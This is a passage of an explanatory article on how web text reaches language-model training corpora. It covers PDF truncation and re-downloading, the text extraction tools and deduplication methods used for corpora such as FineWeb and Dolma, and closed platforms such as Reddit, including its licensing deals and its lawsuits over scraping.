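The success of a second download depends heavily on how soon it happens. *CCpdf* (Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues, 2023) used addresses from the May 2022 crawl, the latest then available, and obtained 90.8% of 1.3 million PDFs, including many that Common Crawl had stored whole. The figures in Digital Corpora's *CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED Metadata* imply that the NASA team obtained about 95% of the truncated files it wanted. About half of its failures came from hosts that the team stopped contacting because they had refused so many requests.

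For FinePDFs, Hugging Face went back through more than a decade of crawls and tried to fetch 303 million truncated files. It retrieved 162 million, or 53.5%. Of the original list, 137 million files (about 45%) were retrieved and of the right type, totaling 826 TB. The team expected older links to fail more often but was surprised by how many were dead. The fragments in Common Crawl may be all that is left of the documents at those dead links on the public web.

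FinePDFs also used the PDFs that the crawler had stored whole, and the finished dataset has about 3 trillion tokens in 475 million documents. The longest 5% of its documents each exceed about 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000–13,000 in corpora made from web pages. Hugging Face trained small models on various mixtures and found that adding PDFs to web text produced better results than the best existing web dataset.

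The 53.5% success rate counts files, and Foppiano objects that it doesn't measure how much text was recovered. If long documents disappear from the web at a different rate than short ones, the share of text recovered could differ a good deal from the share of files. A new download can also return a newer edition of a report, or be blocked by a ban or login requirement that didn't exist when CCBot first visited.

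### A higher limit or a different rule

Foppiano concludes that Common Crawl needs a "size-aware fetch policy for large PDFs" rather than a still higher limit. The argument rests on how much readable text a longer fragment adds for files that remain truncated:

| Full size of the PDF | Documents | Text recovered at 1 MiB | Text recovered at 5 MiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 MiB | 179,810 | 4.9% | 22.4% |
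| 10–25 MiB | 99,831 | 2.6% | 9.0% |
| 25–50 MiB | 25,700 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 50–100 MiB | 8,683 | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Over 100 MiB | 2,150 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The recovery rates, which are for PyMuPDF, show that fragments of very large PDFs are nearly worthless. Under the 5 MiB limit, the archive would keep 5.1 TiB of the 2021 PDFs, of which 2.2 TiB would be about 471,000 fragments of 5 MiB each. PyMuPDF got no text from 78% of the fragments it processed. A crawler would use its space better if it stored such files whole or skipped them.

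The table is weaker evidence against a higher limit for PDFs, because a high enough limit would cut off few documents. About 88% of the documents in the table are smaller than 25 MiB, so a 25 MiB limit would capture them whole. The largest documents may hold a disproportionate share of the remaining text, as Foppiano suggests, but the paper doesn't report how much text each size group contains.

Google already sets its limits by file type. Googlebot fetches the first 2 MB of a web page and the first 64 MB of a PDF, both measured uncompressed. It would therefore get the whole 12 MB service manual, although its limit for HTML is less than half of Common Crawl's. Google's other crawlers stop at 15 MB by default. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Googlebot File Size Limit Docs* reports that Google presented these numbers as a clarification of its documentation and announced no change in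 behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published limits for GPTBot or ClaudeBot.

Nagel raised the idea of limits by file type in 2022, partly because a high limit for everything could fill the archive with software packages and videos. The extra storage for PDFs alone looks manageable. Storing every file in the 2021 collection whole would take 4.3 TiB more than cutting them off at 5 MiB. The November 2026 snapshot probably has about 13 million PDFs, judging by their usual share. If their average size is the same, storing them whole would take around 7 TiB more, which is 8% of the total size of that snapshot's WARC files. Common Crawl would also have to limit the bytes it stores from each domain, in addition to the pages, because a single archive of scanned newspapers could otherwise take up as much space as thousands of small sites.

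## What text extraction and deduplication remove

Even when CCBot fetches a whole page, text extraction and then deduplication can remove most of its words before a model trains on it.

### How a tool picks out the main content

Most large open corpora rely on one of three tools to extract text from web pages. jusText cuts the HTML into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its share of link text, and how many common words such as "the" and "of" it contains. Trafilatura has a longer set of rules, which also detect lists, tables and comments, and can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse applies simple patterns to the HTML tags and is built for speed. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb and RefinedWeb use trafilatura, the research corpus DCLM uses Resiliparse, and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. C4 and the original Dolma took the ready-made text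 in Common Crawl's WET files.

Extraction rules that discard comment sections as clutter suit news articles, where one container holds the author's text and readers' comments follow below. On a forum, the replies are the main content, but the software often labels each one as a comment in the HTML, so a tool that follows these rules removes the thread.

Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, measured the damage by running 13 tools on pages of seven types. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of extracted words that belong to the main content) with recall R (the share of the main content's words that the tool extracted):

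F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A tool that returned only the opening post of the knitting thread, with a tenth of its words, would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18. These are the results for some of the tools and page types:

| Page type | Pages | Trafilatura | Resiliparse | MinerU-HTML | rs-trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 793 | 0.924 | 0.871 | 0.928 | 0.932 |
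| Documentation | 91 | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.931 |
| Forums | 113 | 0.575 | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Products | 119 | 0.562 | 0.608 | 0.619 | 0.670 |

Foley wrote rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, which inflates its scores here, but it also came first on a separate set of 511 pages. MinerU-HTML uses a small language model to label each part of a page. It took about 1.6 seconds per page on a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.03 seconds for Resiliparse on an ordinary machine.

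*AICC* (2025), which presents MinerU-HTML, also gives trafilatura a low score on forums and question-and-answer pages, 0.575 on a different measure. It scores Resiliparse even lower, at 0.535. Trafilatura therefore seems to be weak on forums, but Resiliparse's advantage may depend on which pages are tested.

Some corpus builders drop comments on purpose. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) set trafilatura to leave them out when building a corpus from 26 crawls of German academic websites. They also required more than 300 characters of extracted text. This rule and failed extractions together removed 58% of the HTML captures. Comments aren't always removed, though, and Graf and colleagues expected most planted comments to survive extraction.

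### Tables, code and pages that only one tool keeps

jusText generally drops tables, and it often drops code too, probably because code has so few common words. Trafilatura keeps tables but can lose the contents of cells, and it removes line breaks and indentation from code, which changes the meaning of a program in Python. Li and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then asked them questions about Wikipedia tables. The models scored 11.9% with Resiliparse's text, 3.7% with trafilatura's and 1.6% with jusText's.

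The difference barely affects scores on broad benchmarks. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on the output of the three tools averaged between 44.0% and 44.7%, while those trained on the WET text averaged 40.6%. A builder who picks a tool by its average score could therefore lose most tables without noticing.

The choice of tool also affects which pages survive, because later filters run on the extracted text. If a tool keeps only the three sentences that open the knitting thread, a minimum-length rule may remove the page. Li and colleagues ran the same pages through all three tools, then applied identical filters and deduplication. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, only 39% survived with more than one. Many of the others were probably near the quality filter's cut-off, where small differences in the text determine whether a page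 passes.

Combining the three sets gave about 46% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, and up to 71% more with a looser quality filter for the other two tools. Another round of deduplication cut the largest gain to 58%. Models trained on the combined text did about as well as before, so a corpus made with one tool lacks much text that its builder would have accepted.

### Exact copies, near-duplicates and repeated passages

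Exact deduplication computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each document's text and keeps one document per hash. Two documents that differ by a single comma have different hashes, so both are kept. Idahl and colleagues used exact deduplication to reduce 786 million texts to 111 million. Much of the reduction came from removing repeated captures of the same sites.

Near-duplicate deduplication removes whole documents that closely resemble another one. Repeated-passage deduplication cuts a passage, such as a copyright notice, out of documents that otherwise differ. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, removed repeats of 50 tokens or more using a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts copies of a passage next to each other, so a program can find all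 repeats in one pass.

### MinHash step by step

A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare directly. Most builders find near-duplicates with MinHash, a four-step method that Andrei Broder published in 1997.

1. The program breaks each document into overlapping word sequences, often five words long. "Take out the sponge bar before you pull the carriage" has ten words and six such sequences.
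2. The measure of resemblance is Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number of different sequences in both together. If a copy of the sentence ends in "lever", the two versions share five of seven sequences, a similarity of 0.71. If "bar" becomes "strip" instead, they share one of eleven, or 0.09. In a page of 1,000 words, one changed word affects at most five of 996 sequences, and the similarity stays at 0.99.
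3. A hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Every sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents agree only if that sequence occurs in both. The chance of agreement therefore equals their Jaccard similarity, s. Using many hash functions gives each document a list of such numbers.
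4. The program splits the list into b bands of r numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all r numbers agree in at least one band. The program finds these pairs by sorting the bands, without comparing every document with every other.

One band agrees completely with probability s^r. All b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance that the program picks out a pair is

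1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 numbers for FineWeb. At a similarity of 0.75, one band agrees with probability 0.75^8, or 0.10. All 14 fail with probability 0.90^14, or 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance of a match. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which takes 80 times as many hash functions but separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones more sharply:

| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
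|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |

Some builders check each candidate pair before deleting anything. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes using 16 bands of 4 hashes, which selects 64% of pairs with a similarity of only 0.50. The builders then computed the exact similarity and counted only pairs at 0.80 or above as duplicates. FineWeb's builders accepted every candidate pair. They also joined matches into clusters, so if A matches B and B matches C, only one of the three survives, even if A and C are quite different.

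### Why builders began to deduplicate

Lee and colleagues argued for thorough deduplication in 2021. C4's builders had already removed some repeated text, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared more than 60,000 times in the dataset. Near-duplicates made up 3% of C4's documents and almost 14% of those in RealNews, a corpus of news articles.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compares models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4 before and after deduplication. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. That share was 0.19% with near-duplicates removed and 0.14% with repeated passages removed. Repetition thus made the models copy more of their training data, which matters most if the text is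 private. It also wasted training, since models trained on the deduplicated corpora reached the same or better accuracy in fewer steps.

### FineWeb's experiment

In 2024, Penedo and colleagues tried to remove every duplicate from FineWeb, which had about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They ran MinHash across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest and checking each older one against those already processed. This removed around 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall. A model trained on a 350-billion-token sample of the remaining text did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

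They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, ignoring copies in other snapshots. This left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of the same size matched one trained on RefinedWeb, which had performed much better than the first attempt.

To find out why, they examined a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplication across snapshots had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text performed better, and the kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted passages.

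Deduplication can lower the share of good pages in a corpus. Suppose an archive has fifty captures of one good repair guide and fifty spam pages, each with its own random keywords. Deduplication across snapshots keeps one copy of the guide and all fifty spam pages, so the good share falls from half to about 2%. The guide is still in the corpus, but it will rarely appear in a random sample used to train a model.

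Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from breaking up clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters smaller than about a hundred does harm. After deduplicating each snapshot separately, they also tried milder ways of deduplicating across snapshots. Keeping one document per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens and deleting repeated lines removed 77.8%, and both methods made the models worse.

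The experiment provides less evidence about heavy repetition, because sampling removes most of the copies. If a page appears 100 times in 20 trillion tokens, a random sample of 350 billion contains fewer than two copies on average. Training on the full dataset would include all 100, making Lee and colleagues' findings on memorisation much more relevant. *DataComp-LM* (2024) also found that many duplicates remained in DCLM without apparent harm, and offered the same two explanations: only very large clusters matter, or aggressive deduplication deletes good documents.

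### The number of copies as a sign of quality

Dataset builders have since separated the task of finding copies from the decision about how often a text should appear in the training data. For *FineWeb2*, a corpus of more than a thousand languages other than English, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) deduplicated across all snapshots, recorded the size of each cluster of copies, and then repeated some of the surviving texts. They set the number of repeats, from 1 to 10, by how often their quality filters rejected documents from clusters of each size. In most languages they checked, the filters most often rejected texts with a single copy or extremely many copies, so texts in between got the most repeats.

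Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested the number of copies directly. They selected 138 billion tokens from DCLM in several ways and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each selection:

| Selection | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Random clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 |
| One copy of every text, then a random sample | 41.7 |
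| Random sample without further deduplication | 44.4 |
| One copy of each text that had at least seven | 45.8 |
| One copy of each text ranked high by both copies and a quality classifier | 46.1 |

The fourth selection did well even though it discarded more than 96% of the documents. Such a rule would discard the knitting thread, which exists nowhere else. The number of copies also partly reflects how often CCBot visits a site, so a thread on a poorly linked forum may count as unique only because the crawler visited once. Builders who use the count as one signal among several, as in *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), are less likely to discard such text.

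*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Dolma 3's builders cut 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion by removing exact copies, then to 9.8 billion by removing near-duplicates. They then cut out repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, which were 14% of the remaining text. They accepted that deduplication would discard information about how many copies each text had, and used a quality classifier to decide which texts to repeat, up to seven times. Selection by topic and quality kept at least two-thirds of the deduplicated web documents out of the final training mix, far more documents than near-duplicate removal had discarded.

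### Four difficult kinds of repetition

News agencies supply the same story to many newspapers, and Lee and colleagues found pairs of articles that differed only in whether they opened with a town's name or with "(AP)". MinHash catches such pairs, which exact deduplication misses. If a newspaper adds 50 words to the end of a 500-word story, the similarity is 0.91 and FineWeb's settings will almost certainly match the two versions. The added words, perhaps the only local reporting, are lost if deduplication keeps the agency's version. If another newspaper prints only the first 300 words, the similarity is 0.60 and the chance of a match is about 20%, so both versions will probably stay.

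Software licences appear on huge numbers of pages for legal reasons, so their frequency isn't a measure of their quality as prose. MinHash keeps a licence when the surrounding pages differ, but repeated-passage deduplication removes it. Dolma 3's builders kept at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, unlike earlier users of suffix arrays. They also split the corpus into 57 parts and processed each separately, so a very common licence should remain at least 57 times. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) criticises such splitting because the number of copies kept depends on how they happened to be distributed among the parts. Lee and colleagues raise a related worry that removing credit lines repeated across many documents could leave a model with the content but no record of who wrote it.

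Removing repeated passages can damage forum threads, because members quote each other. Suppose the fix for the jammed carriage is a 120-word post on the first page of the thread, and someone on the second page quotes it in full and adds, "This worked on mine too." The two pages differ enough for MinHash to keep both, but repeated-passage deduplication may delete either copy of the fix. If it deletes the quotation, the second page no longer shows what "this" refers to. Dolma 3's method also removes short stretches of text between two repeated passages, so if a member quotes a long post in pieces and answers each piece with a line, it could delete the answers too.

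The fourth case is a page that changes a little every month, such as the forum's 1,000-word guide to spare parts. If the owner changes five scattered words each month, consecutive versions have a similarity of 0.95 and are practically certain to match. January's and December's versions have a similarity of only 0.57 and would match directly only 14% of the time, but chains of matches still put all twelve versions in one cluster. Deduplication then discards eleven sets of prices or part numbers, even though some of the versions are not very similar.

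### Which copy survives

Builders choose the survivor by different rules. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, prefers documents from curated sources to Common Crawl and newer documents to older ones. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, describe a system for corpora that keep growing, which compares each new batch with everything that came before and discards matches from the new batch. The rules would treat the twelve versions of the parts guide as follows, assuming that a crawler captured the page once a month:

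| Work | Copy that stays | Versions of the parts guide |
|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues, FineWeb | A random one in each snapshot | All twelve |
| *Olmo 3* | The newest in each of 32 parts of the corpus | Several, if they fall in different parts |
| *K2-V2* | A curated copy, otherwise the newest | December's |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | The longest | The longest |
| Yang and colleagues | The first to arrive | January's |
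| Idahl and colleagues | Every version whose text differs at all | All twelve |

Deduplication that keeps the newest copy of a page gives a model current prices. It also keeps a recent repost instead of the original, so the address attached to a text may belong to a site that did not write it.

### If the survivor's site later forbids training

Suppose thirty newspapers carry the same agency story, a dataset builder keeps one copy at random, and twelve of the papers later refuse training. There is a 40% chance that the remaining copy came from one of the twelve. If it did, and the builder deletes those papers' text, the corpus loses the story even though the other eighteen papers have not refused. Otherwise, the story stays despite the twelve refusals. A builder who applies the refusals before deduplicating will always keep the story. Honouring every refusal would require deleting every copy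 if any paper refuses. Even that might not follow the wishes of the agency, which owns the story but may not control any of the thirty robots.txt files.

The order also affects measurements. Fan and colleagues removed sites with AI bans from FineWeb-Edu after its builders had deduplicated it. This removed 8% of the tokens, but deduplication may already have deleted copies of some of them from sites without bans.

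Repairing such a loss requires a record of the deleted copies. Idahl and colleagues keep every address and capture date for each text, so a user can see whether another site served the same words. Yang and colleagues' system lets a builder withdraw a whole dataset, for example after a takedown request, and keeps the fingerprints of later copies it had removed because they matched that dataset. This keeps the index correct without a complete rebuild, but the text can't be restored from fingerprints. If the builder withdraws the first copy of a story and doesn't restore the second, the second copy's fingerprint will still make the system reject a third.

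## Kinds of closed platform and who can train on them

Text lost to deduplication is still in Common Crawl's archive, but a discussion among knitting-machine owners on a closed platform may never have been captured. A closed platform is a service whose text an outside crawler can't freely fetch because of a contract, a login, an app, an invitation or encryption. The type of barrier largely determines who else can read the text in bulk.

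### Five barriers

Suppose a member posts the fix for the jammed carriage on five services, each with a different barrier.

On Reddit, anyone can open the post in a browser, but the site's rules forbid crawlers from copying it. Reddit can read every post, and so can companies that pay for a licence. Scrapers that ignore the rules can also read posts if they get past the server's defences. The knitting forum's owner could ban crawlers in the same way, but Reddit makes this decision for millions of writers and can sell access to their posts.

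A service that requires a login sends posts only to account holders, which excludes CCBot. A scraper can register accounts, but it has to accept the service's terms, and the service can close the accounts. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that most large consumer platforms already required logins before Reddit announced its own move towards them.

Some posts can be read only in an app, which requests them from the company's servers through a private interface. The posts have no public web address, so a crawler that follows links can't reach them. The company can still read everything on its servers.

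An invitation-only group shows its posts only to people whom a member or moderator has let in. The platform's owner can usually read them too, and so can any bot (an automated account) that the moderators have installed and allowed to read messages.

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles the message and only the participants' devices can unscramble it, so the company that delivers the message can't read it. Nobody outside the conversation can train on the text unless a participant passes on a copy.

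Many services combine several barriers, and their rules change often:

| Service | What stops an outside crawler | Who can read the text in bulk | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Robots.txt and terms, with more logins planned | Reddit and its licensees | October 2026 |
| X | A login for most pages | X, its sister company xAI and paying API customers | June 2025 |
| Public Facebook groups | A login for most posts | Meta | May 2025 |
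| Private Facebook groups | A login and a moderator's approval | Meta | May 2025 |
| Discord servers | An account and often an invitation | Discord and installed bots | May 2025 |
| Public Telegram channels | Terms against AI scraping | Telegram and anyone with a suitable program | 2025 |
| WeChat official accounts | Crawler rules and a lack of open links | Tencent | 2025 |
| WhatsApp chats | End-to-end encryption | Only the participants | 2025 |

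WeChat's official accounts, which businesses, newspapers and individual writers use to publish articles, are hard to classify. Each article has a web address that opens in an ordinary browser, but readers mostly find articles inside the app. In October 2021, some articles appeared in Google and Bing results. Tencent, which owns WeChat, attributed this to a flaw in its crawler rules and fixed it.

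### Discord and Telegram

A Discord server is a group of chat channels with anywhere from five members to several hundred thousand. Anyone with an account can join the servers listed in Discord's public directory, but a crawler without an account can't read the messages. Discord doesn't encrypt text messages end to end, so the company can read them. Telegram can also read its users' messages, except in "secret chats" between two people, which are encrypted end to end. Telegram's public channels are more open than Discord's servers because many have a web page that shows recent posts without a login. Account holders can also get the history of public channels and groups through Telegram's API, an interface that lets programs request data.

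Researchers have built large collections from both services. Aquino and colleagues at a Brazilian university collected about 2.05 billion Discord messages by 4.7 million users for *Discord Unveiled* (2025). The messages came from 3,167 servers, roughly a tenth of those listed in Discord's directory, and the researchers replaced usernames with codes.

*The Pushshift Telegram Dataset* (2020), by Baumgartner and colleagues, contains 317 million messages from about 27,800 channels. The researchers started with a few hundred channels, mostly about far-right politics and cryptocurrency, and found others through forwarded messages. The dataset therefore overrepresents communities connected to those first channels and is a poor sample of Telegram as a whole.

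The main objection to these collections is that members didn't agree to them. A person who joins a listed server knows that strangers can read the conversation, but may not expect anyone to copy ten years of it into a downloadable file. Replacing usernames doesn't remove names, employers or illnesses mentioned in the messages, and a member who later deletes a message can't delete it from copies of the dataset. The researchers' best defence is that anyone could have joined the servers and read the same messages. This defence is stronger for a server with 200,000 members than for one with thirty, although the same directory can list both.

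Discord and Telegram forbid AI training on their users' messages without permission. Discord's developer rules cover messages obtained through its API, while Telegram bans scraping for AI more broadly. The companies usually enforce these rules after the messages have been copied. In 2024, for example, the website Spy.pet sold access to messages from more than 14,000 Discord servers until Discord closed the accounts that were collecting them.

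Administrators can also open a Discord server's help channels to the web by installing Answer Overflow, which publishes them as ordinary web pages. If the knitting-machine owners used it for their repair channel, CCBot could reach the fix.

### How Reddit closed its text

Reddit had more than 27 billion posts and comments by the third quarter of 2026, according to Fischer. For most of Reddit's history, outsiders could download them through a free API. Pushshift, an independent archive, copied most of the site this way. Dolma's Reddit text comes from Pushshift and covers December 2005 to March 2023.

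In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge large users of its API, and it later set a price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost around $20 million a year. Its developer shut it down, and thousands of Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest against the pricing.

The price of Reddit's API would hardly have mattered to an AI company. One request can return up to 100 items, so 27 billion items would take at least 270 million requests and cost about $65,000. The API terms were a bigger obstacle, because they gave no permission to train models on users' posts.

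In mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt to disallow all crawlers from the entire site. Google kept indexing Reddit under an agreement, but Bing stopped displaying new posts. Reddit exempted the Internet Archive, but in August 2025 it restricted the archive to Reddit's front page because AI companies were taking posts from the archive's copies.

By the time of the robots.txt change, Reddit had already licensed its text to Google, reportedly for $60 million a year, and to OpenAI for an undisclosed sum that the press estimates at about $70 million a year. Reddit's prospectus valued all the data licences it had signed in January 2024 at $203 million over two to three years. Fischer reports that Reddit's non-advertising revenue was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026. If Google still pays $60 million a year in equal quarterly instalments, $15 million of that came from Google and at most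 $33 million from OpenAI. The press estimate for OpenAI is therefore possible, but the accounts don't confirm it.

Google's licence with Reddit may not last. IT之家's *AI侵蚀流量* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report of 21 July 2026, says the contract is close to its end and Reddit has not decided whether to renew it. TMTPost's *Reddit跌超10%，据报考虑终止谷歌对其平台的访问权限* says Reddit's executives were considering ending Google's access because its AI summaries answer questions on the search page and users no longer click through. Neither company appears to have announced the outcome of the talks.

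### Reddit's planned login

On 29 October 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would become "a primarily logged-in experience". In the second quarter, 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors were logged out (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*). Logged-out visitors still made up nearly 59% of the total in the third quarter, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*.

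Reddit plans to test the change outside the United States before extending it. The homepage will stay open, and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked post. The company hasn't decided what else logged-out visitors can read.

Huffman's reasons include protecting data, safety regulation, a better product and more advertising revenue. He wrote that "the vast majority" of unauthorised access happens through logged-out pages, but gave no figures. This is plausible because a scraper needs no account to read those pages. But Reddit would have a strong reason to require logins even if nobody scraped it. Advertising brings in almost 95% of its revenue, and its chief operating officer told Fischer that logged-in users engage about five times as much as logged-out ones.

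The change makes little difference to Common Crawl, because Reddit's robots.txt already bans CCBot. It will mainly affect scrapers that ignore the file and people who read without an account. Scrapers may still get through if Reddit keeps posts open to visitors who follow links to them, since a program with a list of thread addresses could imitate such a visitor.

### The suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a law firm's case summary, lists five claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with Reddit's property, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Reddit alleges that Anthropic took users' posts to train Claude without authorisation, and that Anthropic disregarded Reddit's robots.txt file while publicly claiming to respect robots.txt.

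None of these is a copyright claim. Users generally hold the copyright in their posts. An AI company can also answer a copyright claim by arguing fair use, which isn't a defence to breach of contract. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thinks Reddit wants to avoid a pure copyright fight because copyright claims are harder to prove.

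Anthropic moved the case to federal court by arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying. US copyright law overrides a state claim if copyright covers that kind of material and the state right is equivalent to one that copyright already grants. Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's content met the first condition but its claims did not meet the second, because each had an extra element, such as the user agreement's limits on how visitors may access the site. She sent the case back to state court in March 2026.

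Her order decides only which court should hear the case. It contains statements that sound like a verdict, including a finding that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but these rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The state court doesn't appear to have ruled on the merits by early December 2026.

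### The suit against Perplexity and its suppliers

In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data suppliers, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in New York. Reddit's complaint (2025) alleges that the suppliers couldn't get past Reddit's defences, so they copied its text from Google's search results instead, disguising their scrapers as ordinary people. Perplexity allegedly used SerpApi's tool to collect excerpts of Reddit posts for its answers. The case therefore concerns the use of retrieved text in answers (grounding) more directly than training.

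Google protects its results with SearchGuard, a system of script challenges and puzzles meant to stop automated visitors. Reddit relies mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works. SerpApi and Perplexity replied that SearchGuard can't control access to results that any person can read.

Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected that argument on 31 July 2026 and allowed most of the claims under the Act to proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes his comparison to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. If other courts agree, evading a bot challenge on a public page could be unlawful even though any person can read the page for free. Robots.txt is only a request to stay away, so this reasoning doesn't easily apply to a crawler that ignores it.

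Perplexity had argued that a company isn't liable for "merely buying scraped data", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). The judge found it plausible that Perplexity had done more than buy data, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the queries itself. The ruling leaves that defense more open to a company that buys a finished dataset and has no part in collecting it.

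Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. Judge Engelmayer held that the DMCA protects anyone injured by the bypassing of access controls, including companies that don't own the copyright. Reddit also owns the copyright in tens of thousands of posts that it wrote itself. A California judge had recently dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, though Google may refile it. Engelmayer distinguished that case because Reddit had described in much more detail how its licence with Google restricted access.

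Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's state claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because he considered them copyright claims in substance. Thompson had let claims with the same names stand against Anthropic. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic allegedly took posts from Reddit's own servers, where the user agreement applied, while SerpApi took them from Google's. A platform may therefore have fewer legal options against companies that copy its text from somewhere else.

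The July decision also settles only whether the claims can proceed. The suit was apparently still active in the autumn. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that by mid-November Perplexity had given up trying to hire Proskauer Rose, a law firm that had previously represented Reddit.

In a statement distributed by PR Newswire (2026), SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, objects on moral grounds that Reddit wants to make money from posts that millions of people shared publicly and freely. Reddit does collect the licence fees, but it can also offer users some protection that scraping doesn't. Huffman wrote that Reddit's licences restrict how companies may use and present the posts. Scrapers, by contrast, can keep copies of posts that users have deleted. Engelmayer gave particular weight to Reddit's delete function because people use the site to discuss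 subjects such as addiction and fertility.

### How owners use their own platforms

A platform's owner doesn't need a crawler, because the text is already on its servers. Its terms of service, privacy law and its public promises determine whether it may train on that text.

Meta trains on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. It paused its plans for the European Union in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, then began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 after a German court refused to stop it. Europeans can object through a form. Meta says the training excludes private messages. It covers only public posts, so it should also exclude discussions in private Facebook groups. Meta can read those discussions, so their exclusion depends on its policy.

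WhatsApp's encryption prevents Meta from reading ordinary chats. But messages that someone in a chat shares with Meta's AI assistant go to Meta, which may use them for training. In 2025, WhatsApp added a setting that lets members block the assistant and stop others from exporting a chat, though it doesn't prevent screenshots.

X's terms have explicitly allowed it to train AI models on users' posts since November 2024, though users can refuse in their settings. Ireland's regulator took X to court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using certain EU posts for training. The regulator opened a formal inquiry in April 2025. The AI company xAI bought X in March 2025. In June 2025, X prohibited outside developers from using its posts to train large general-purpose models, so a competitor that pays for the API doesn't get the same rights as xAI.

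Google trains models on some YouTube videos, which contain a lot of speech that software can transcribe. YouTube's terms forbid others from scraping the site without permission. Google also stores private email, but in November 2025 it denied using the contents of Gmail to train Gemini.

Less is public about Tencent. Its chatbot Yuanbao can search articles from WeChat's official accounts, which outside search engines mostly can't. But Tencent doesn't appear to have published a list of the WeChat text in its training data. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require developers to use lawfully obtained data and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

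### Who gains and who loses when a platform closes

When Reddit closed its site to crawlers, people who build corpora from Common Crawl lost access to new posts, but Google and OpenAI had licences. If the fix for the jammed carriage appeared in a new Reddit thread, it would be missing from an open corpus but could still be in OpenAI's training data. Licensed text can also be better than crawled text, because an API can supply each comment separately, with its score and its place in the thread, so the buyer doesn't have to extract the conversation from a web page. X's restrictions similarly favour xAI over universities and smaller companies.

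The largest companies therefore lack less than the gaps in Common Crawl suggest. The gaps are a better guide to what open projects lack, though these projects can still use old copies, such as the Reddit text in Dolma.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. A university group might use the Act to obtain public posts from X for a study of disinformation, but the Act gives it no right to turn those posts into an open training corpus.

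## Whether discussion has left the open web

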